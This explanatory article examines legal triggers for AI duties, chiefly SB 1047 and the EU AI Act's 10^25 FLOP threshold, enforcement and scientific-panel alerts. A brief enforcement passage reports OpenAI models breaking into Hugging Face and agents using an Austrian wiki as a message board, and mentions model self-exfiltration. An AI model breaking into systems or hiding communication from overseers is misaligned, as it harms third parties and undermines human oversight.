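# Legally binding obligations triggered by AI capability milestones

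## What a legal trigger is and what it is made of

Several laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on a developer only once one of its models, or the company itself, crosses a threshold set by the law. The trigger is the condition that puts the duty into effect. The European Union's AI Act uses this approach for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have similar statutes, and some proposals would ban models above a certain threshold. Most of these laws target frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, though each law has its own definition.

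Most legal duties don't need a trigger. A prohibition on fraud, for example, binds everyone from the day it takes effect. A triggered duty also takes effect on a fixed day, but it may bind no one at first. If a law required strong security around any model that can talk a novice through building a biological weapon, the requirement would apply to no one until somebody trained such a model.

Legislators draft laws this way partly because nobody knows when, or whether, a given capability will arrive. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argued that people who disagree about timing can still agree on a conditional rule. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect the protections soon, and those who think such models are decades away can expect the rule to require little more than tests to confirm that it does not apply yet. They still have to agree on how capable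 a model must be before the rule applies, which is often the harder argument.

A trigger also spares small companies from heavier duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares AI thresholds with older ones. US wage law exempts many businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping rules, while the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. In both cases, legislators impose heavier duties where they think the risk justifies the paperwork.

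A published trigger also gives developers fair notice, so they can plan around it even if they dislike it. In 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

### The five parts

Every trigger has five parts, and California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows them clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) sets out how the bill's definition of a covered model changed over several drafts, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the duties attached to it.

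| Part | Meaning | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What someone has to measure | Computation used in training, and what it cost |
| Line | The value that separates covered from uncovered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| Determination | Who finds that a model has crossed the line | The developer, making a reasonable assessment of the cost |
| Duty | What the developer must then do | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million |
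| Revision | How the line, or a model's status, can later change | From 2027 a state agency could reset the computation figure, but only a new statute could change the $100 million |

The third and fifth rows matter at least as much as the second, which public argument tends to focus on. If the developer alone decides whether it is covered, it can decide that it is not. Bommasani and colleagues cited earlier AI policy in New York as a case where self-determination risked widespread non-compliance. The alternative is designation, a formal decision by an authority that a model or company falls in the regulated class, but the authority needs enough staff and access to tell which ones do.

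How easily a threshold can be revised depends on whether it is set in a statute or a regulation. A legislature can change a threshold in a statute only by passing another statute. An agency can change one in a regulation more easily, although in the United States the usual process of notice and public comment still takes from several months to several years, as Bullock and colleagues noted. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a legislature that wants an agency to update the threshold would do well to say so explicitly.

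A model's legal status can change even when the numerical threshold does not. Bullock and colleagues described a definition under which a model would count as "frontier" only while its capabilities were unfamiliar, and would lose that status once regulators understood it. US chemicals law is a rough precedent, since it treats a substance as new if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps.

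### Compute thresholds

The most common quantity in AI triggers so far is training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is a trigger set at a specific number of FLOP, typically 10^25 or 10^26.

Developers can estimate the total before training begins, from two numbers they have to choose anyway:

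C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones.

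Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because Meta published the figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total that Meta gave. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws, so the same training run falls in the EU's regulated class but well short of the states'. Training compute depends on model size as well as the amount of data. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama, but *UberWeb* puts its training compute at only 1.7 × 10^24.

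A second way to count compute is to multiply the hours of chip time by the speed at which the chips actually ran. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports examples of both methods from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for another model, trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

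Compute has the great strength that people can know it early. A duty to secure a model during training is of little use if nobody can tell until afterwards whether the model was covered. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check the figure without seeing a company's secrets, and that using more compute generally takes more money. A high compute threshold therefore spares small developers almost automatically. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, put the cost of the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

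Compute's weakness is that it is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability as developers learn to get more capability from less of it. The formula also fits "pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, better than it fits what now comes after. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-training compute a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computation a model uses while answering have both grown in importance.

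The formula also doesn't settle which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data with another model, or computation lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Lawmakers have to choose among the possible answers, and two states with the same number in their statutes could choose differently.

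### Capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold does not use the first proxy and is defined by what a model can do, as shown by tests or expert assessment. It still works when training becomes more efficient, because it covers any model with the dangerous capability, however little that model cost to develop.

It is hard to test whether a model has a dangerous capability. Karnofsky described the ideal experiment for the biological-weapons case. Testers would recruit people with reasonable talent but no relevant expertise, give some of them the model and basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers might instead have volunteers do analogous laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or they can put exam-style questions to the model, which was the usual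 method when Karnofsky wrote. Exam questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous in that way, but a model that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show a model getting near the capability.

Even a failed test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model might succeed with better prompting, further training or extra tools. Capability results also come late, because there must first be a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A separate duty to test that applies earlier and on a different ground would reduce that incentive, which is one argument for using a compute threshold before a capability threshold.

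A risk threshold is a trigger set at a given likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In principle, this is the best kind of trigger because it accounts for who can access a model and how well society has prepared. It also allows a regulator to hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, measured in deaths or dollars.

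But aviation regulators have a long record of flights to work from, while estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable. A company that must stay under a risk figure also has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed using compute as an initial filter for extra scrutiny, capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk chiefly to guide where the capability thresholds are set. They thought compute was too crude a measure to determine on its own whether a risky activity may go ahead.

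### Entity-based triggers

All of these lines apply to a model, whereas an entity-based trigger applies to the company, based on features such as revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that companies change more slowly than models do, so the threshold should need updating less often. The approach also covers dangers that don't lie in any single model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages internal systems. The regulator also never has to decide when an updated model has become a new one. A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have doctrines for treating related firms as one, and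 with so few companies at the frontier, this would be easy to spot.

The more serious weakness is that a capable developer may not look big. Bommasani and colleagues cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. They warned that ordinary measures of size, such as headcount, would miss firms like it while catching large companies that only experiment with AI. Counting only AI spending avoids catching those large companies but does much less to catch small, capable developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that their approach would fall short if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

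### False positives and false negatives

Any threshold will misclassify some models or companies. A false positive is one that the law covers even though its actual danger doesn't justify the burden, and a false negative is one that the law should cover but doesn't. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Adding another condition can do the same, as the drafting of SB 1047 shows. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The capability test guarded against false negatives, since it would still cover a highly capable future model trained with less computing. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and required models to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. The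 cost condition reduced the risk of false positives, because computing gets cheaper and a run of that size might one day be routine.

How much error is tolerable depends on the duty the trigger imposes. If a company must file a report, a false positive wastes some staff time, so a crude measure is good enough. If it must halt a release, the same mistake could mean the company loses its product. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions, which would remove some false positives. They also partly defend imperfect proxies because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

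### From company policies to law

AI companies used conditional rules of this kind before legislators wrote capability thresholds into law. The first "if-then" policies appeared in late 2023. Under these policies, if a model has capability X, the company must delay development or release until protections Y are in place. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, counted three relatively detailed policies by September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy graded models from "low" to "critical" in several areas of risk. Under it, OpenAI could not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards, or further develop one still rated "critical". Google DeepMind's policy named the capabilities but let the company choose the protections case by case.

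In a voluntary policy, the company controls all five parts of the trigger. It chooses the quantity to measure and the threshold, runs the tests, decides what follows and can change any of these. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule prevented it. This is a partisan reading, since ARI campaigns for binding rules. But Karnofsky, who favoured voluntary policies as a first step, also did not expect them to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

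Writing the condition into law prevents the company from revising it and lets an outsider enforce it. The law also binds competitors in the same jurisdiction, which matters because voluntary policies can contain an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. But a legal condition has to be more precise. A company can promise to act when a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe and work out later what that means. A developer facing penalties needs to know beforehand whether a particular model meets the condition, and a court may have to decide afterwards whether it did.

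## The European Union's 10^25 line and what follows from crossing it

Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute only creates a presumption that it belongs to the regulated class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The legal test, which is less precise, is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is one that is specific to such capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market (for example by harming public health or security) and could spread at scale.

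A lower tier covers ordinary general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both tiers through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The safety duties apply only to the higher tier.

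The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### How a model enters the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways for a model to qualify. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level. Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 figure has high-impact capabilities.

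When the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, it had not yet specified any benchmarks for the first route, so compute was the only measurement that could create the presumption.

The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As a result, more and more models exceed the threshold without being near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B is well above it, yet hardly anyone would now call it one of the most advanced models.

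### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Learning in advance matters because developers allocate computing resources before they start training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify at that point if the estimate is above 10^25. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring, because later fine-tuning could still take the model over. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

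A provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it has to prove this itself. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider presumably has an easier case to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

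The Commission has ruled out keeping a model out of the systemic-risk class because of its safeguards. In its view, the risk remains and needs continued assessment. The safeguards do count towards meeting the duties that follow from classification.

Making the argument doesn't suspend those duties. Before rejecting it, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond and see the Commission's file. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still return the model to the class later.

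### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52 in two situations. The simpler one is when a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider may already be in breach, and the Commission can also fine it for failing to notify.

The other use covers models that the Commission considers equivalent to the most advanced ones, whatever their training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the EU's scientific panel. In these cases, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

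For this second kind of designation, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or a stand-in such as cost or energy use) and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. It calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive.

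The number of users has little to do with capability, so a fairly ordinary model could qualify if enough people and companies depend on it. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

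A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation once six months have passed. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model entered the class by crossing 10^25 has to argue against the classification when it notifies, and the article gives it no procedure for removing the model from the class as it ages. This is an odd gap in a law whose standard is supposed to move with the frontier. The provider could presumably argue that an old model no longer meets the test in Article 51, but without a set process or deadline.

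### The duties

Article 55 adds four main duties for models in the class. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists them in plain terms:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the model against theft and misuse with adequate cybersecurity

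The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that a provider must report. These include theft of the model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

The duties also apply throughout the model's lifecycle. In the Commission's reading, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. The provider therefore has to keep assessing risks through training, release and use, with more thorough checks before important decisions. Releasing a model under an open-source licence exempts ordinary general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not those in the higher class.

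A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has to do more work and answer more questions, but none of the four duties bans a model, and no level of capability automatically stops a release. The threshold is close to the initial filter that Koessler and colleagues had in mind for compute.

Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states' AI Board have assessed as adequate. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it is expected to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access.

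### Counting to 10^25

Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a compute threshold should include computation used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission says it usually should. Under its guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Computation | Does it count? |
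|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the company throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the company merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including red-teaming | No |
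| Failed experiments and exploratory research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training | No |

Computation lost when a run crashes is on neither list. Under the general rule, it seems not to count, since it adds nothing to the finished model.

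A made-up example shows how much the details can matter. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (14 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. The company then has the model write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which it keeps private. Generating text involves no learning, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6:

2 × 10^11 × (10 × 10^12) = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

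The company keeps the best tenth, one trillion tokens, and trains the model on it:

6 × 10^11 × (1 × 10^12) = 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission. If the total had included only the text the company kept, it would have been about 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. A company near the threshold could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the line. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a company cannot lower its count by using the less precise arithmetic that modern chips perform faster.

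### Companies that modify another company's model

Many companies adapt somebody else's model rather than train one from scratch. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission considers it one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

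For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that much, a company would have to train the whole model on roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (5.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the amount needed, so it would not become the provider under this test.

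If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, companies that don't know how much compute it took and can't estimate it use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model of Llama's size, that is around 1.4 trillion tokens.

A company that meets the test by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version, including notification. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

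The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It is also a weak test of danger, because a company may need very little training to undo a model's safeguards. But the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a modification that used less compute had significantly changed the systemic risk.

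### Changing the threshold

Like the state agency in SB 1047, the Commission can change the compute figure. It does so through "delegated acts", which are rules it adopts under authority granted in a law, so it does not need to reopen the whole Act. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a set period.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to raise or lower the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Article 52 also allows the Commission to update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

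More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model now takes less compute to train. But growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, since 10^25 no longer singles out the most advanced models. Benchmarks could ease this conflict by identifying capable models directly, though they would bring in all the difficulties of capability testing. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

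### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also impose fines for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before it orders measures, it will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the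 provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make those binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The European Commission can ask for access to source code, to the model's weights (the parameter values learned in training) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators try. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking for conflicts of interest such as recent contracts with the provider.

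The same regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A fine takes longer because the provider must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

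By then the incident-reporting duty was already under strain. In July, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news service Yicai. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

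On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

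Much less is public about the trigger itself. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published that list or made public any designation or rebuttal decision. Providers may well have notified it of many models privately, but without a list, outsiders can't easily check whether a company has made a required notification.

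### Models kept in-house

The Hugging Face break-in also sharpened an argument about whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

The case against covering models used only internally rests on the Act's definitions. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On this reading, a developer could use a very capable model internally indefinitely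 without taking on any of the duties.

The European Commission takes a broader view of what counts as placing a model on the market. Its guidelines include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that handles a company's European customer complaints would probably count. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might count too, depending on how strictly one reads "essential". A model that only runs research experiments is the hardest case, because its developer can point to the exclusion for research.

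The Commission's lifecycle concept closes part of this gap. If a company releases a model, its duties to assess risk apply from the start of pre-training, including any period when only employees could use the model. Since everything a provider develops from one pre-training run counts as the same model, an internal version of a released model seems to be covered too. The gap remains for models that come from a separate pre-training run and that the company never offers to anyone.

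In-house models may matter most. Andrš argues that whether the Act covers them is especially important for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because much of that work happens inside the company. Andrš concludes that companies can't assume an in-house model is out of scope. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis by Pistillo that goes further and finds that the Act covers internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. The guidelines support the broader reading for models that help deliver a product. The text is much less clear for pure research models, and a provider that disagreed with the Commission could take the question to court.

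### Is compute the wrong measure?

Critics of the 10^25 threshold argue that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Ansari cites Hooker's argument that the relationship between the two is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. The threshold also ignores the compute a model uses while answering. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful for a first screening but can't support a whole system of regulation.

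The Commission concedes part of this criticism. In its guidelines, it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable basis for now for deciding which models count as general-purpose. The 10^25 threshold is easier to defend because a provider can rebut the presumption if its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII partly addresses the complaint about computation after training by letting the Commission consider a model's tools and autonomy.

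Correcting for a harmless model above 10^25 is easier than correcting for a dangerous one below it, because the harmless model's provider knows about it and has a strong reason to come forward. Providers have no duty to notify anyone of a dangerous model below 10^25, so the Commission has to find it through its own monitoring, a complaint or an alert.

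## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to issue alerts

The EU's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model that falls below the 10^25 threshold. The panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 68 of the AI Act, and its formal warning is called a qualified alert. An alert obliges the AI Office to evaluate the panel's evidence and decide, normally within two weeks, whether to act, but it places no duties on the company that developed the model.

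artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, a copy of the legal text, lists the panel's other tasks. It advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, supports national authorities that ask for help, and contributes to benchmarks and other ways of testing models. The work on benchmarks could turn out to be important, because it could give the Commission an alternative to compute for deciding which models have "high-impact capabilities".

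### Selection and independence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission must appoint between one and three people from each of these 30 countries, if it finds qualified applicants and can still cover the main areas of expertise. The national minimum can therefore fill 30 of the 60 seats.

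On the European Commission's published list, 11 of the 60 members come from other countries, including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China. The rules allow up to 12.

Applicants to the panel needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). These areas include cyberattacks, risk assessment and the measurement of training compute. Members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*; and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

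During their term, members can't work for any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and the relevant interests of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding over the previous five years, along with current investments.

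Anyone who has worked at an AI company must list the job on the form, but it doesn't disqualify them. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. This seems a sensible compromise, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, and a ban on former employees would deprive the panel of much of that knowledge.

Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission has considerable influence over how the panel runs. Its AI Office and its research service, the Joint Research Centre, provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure before the panel can adopt them. The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

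The Commission pays panel members only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but the regulation provides no pay for that work.

### Getting information from a provider

The panel has to go through the AI Office to get documents from a provider, because it can't demand them itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may then send the provider a request, but it doesn't have to.

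A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, makes a request for information with the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request is limited to what the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the provider's interest in protecting trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly on the requests and its decisions to the AI Board, where the member states sit, so they would notice repeated refusals.

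When information arrives, only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) can see it, and only for a limited time. They must first promise to use it solely for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential.

These limits protect companies, but they leave most members to vote on an alert without having seen the provider's documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members relying on whatever the three colleagues who had seen the documents could tell them.

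Only an appointed rapporteur can request information, and under the regulation the Commission or the secretariat makes the appointment. Members can start an alert without permission, but the regulation doesn't specify whether they can then choose a rapporteur themselves. If they can't, an alert that the Commission would rather not receive might have to rely on public evidence.

### One alert, step by step

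Suppose a company releases a model in Europe that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This is below the threshold, so the company did not have to notify the Commission. Several panel members test the model and find it as good as the best models at discovering security flaws in software.

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51 and so belongs in the systemic-risk class.

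In this example, the panel could use either ground or both. To show a concrete risk, it would need to identify a particular danger, such as attacks on hospital networks in several member states. To argue that the model belongs in the class, it could cite test results showing that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard for both grounds, which is appropriate because the panel can't see the company's records.

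The members then draft the alert. It must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include any other information the panel considers relevant, including what members gathered themselves, which would cover their own tests. If they want outside evidence, three members can propose a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested parties. The secretariat has to publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, which could reveal the panel's concerns before it has voted.

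An alert needs the support of at least 31 of the panel's 60 members. Because this is a majority of the whole panel, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect by allowing a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.

The panel sends the alert through a secure online system and can later correct or withdraw it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, which postpones the deadline. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

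| Step | Support needed on the panel | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | 3 members | The chair and the secretariat |
| Request information from a provider | 20 members | The AI Office, then the Commission |
| Issue an alert | 31 members | The panel |
| Use legal powers after an alert | None | The Commission, through the AI Office |

Article 90 says that the Commission "may" exercise its powers after an alert, so it doesn't have to act even if all 60 experts vote for the alert. Recital 163 describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which makes the process sound more automatic than it is. Like the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee, the panel advises an authority that makes the decision.

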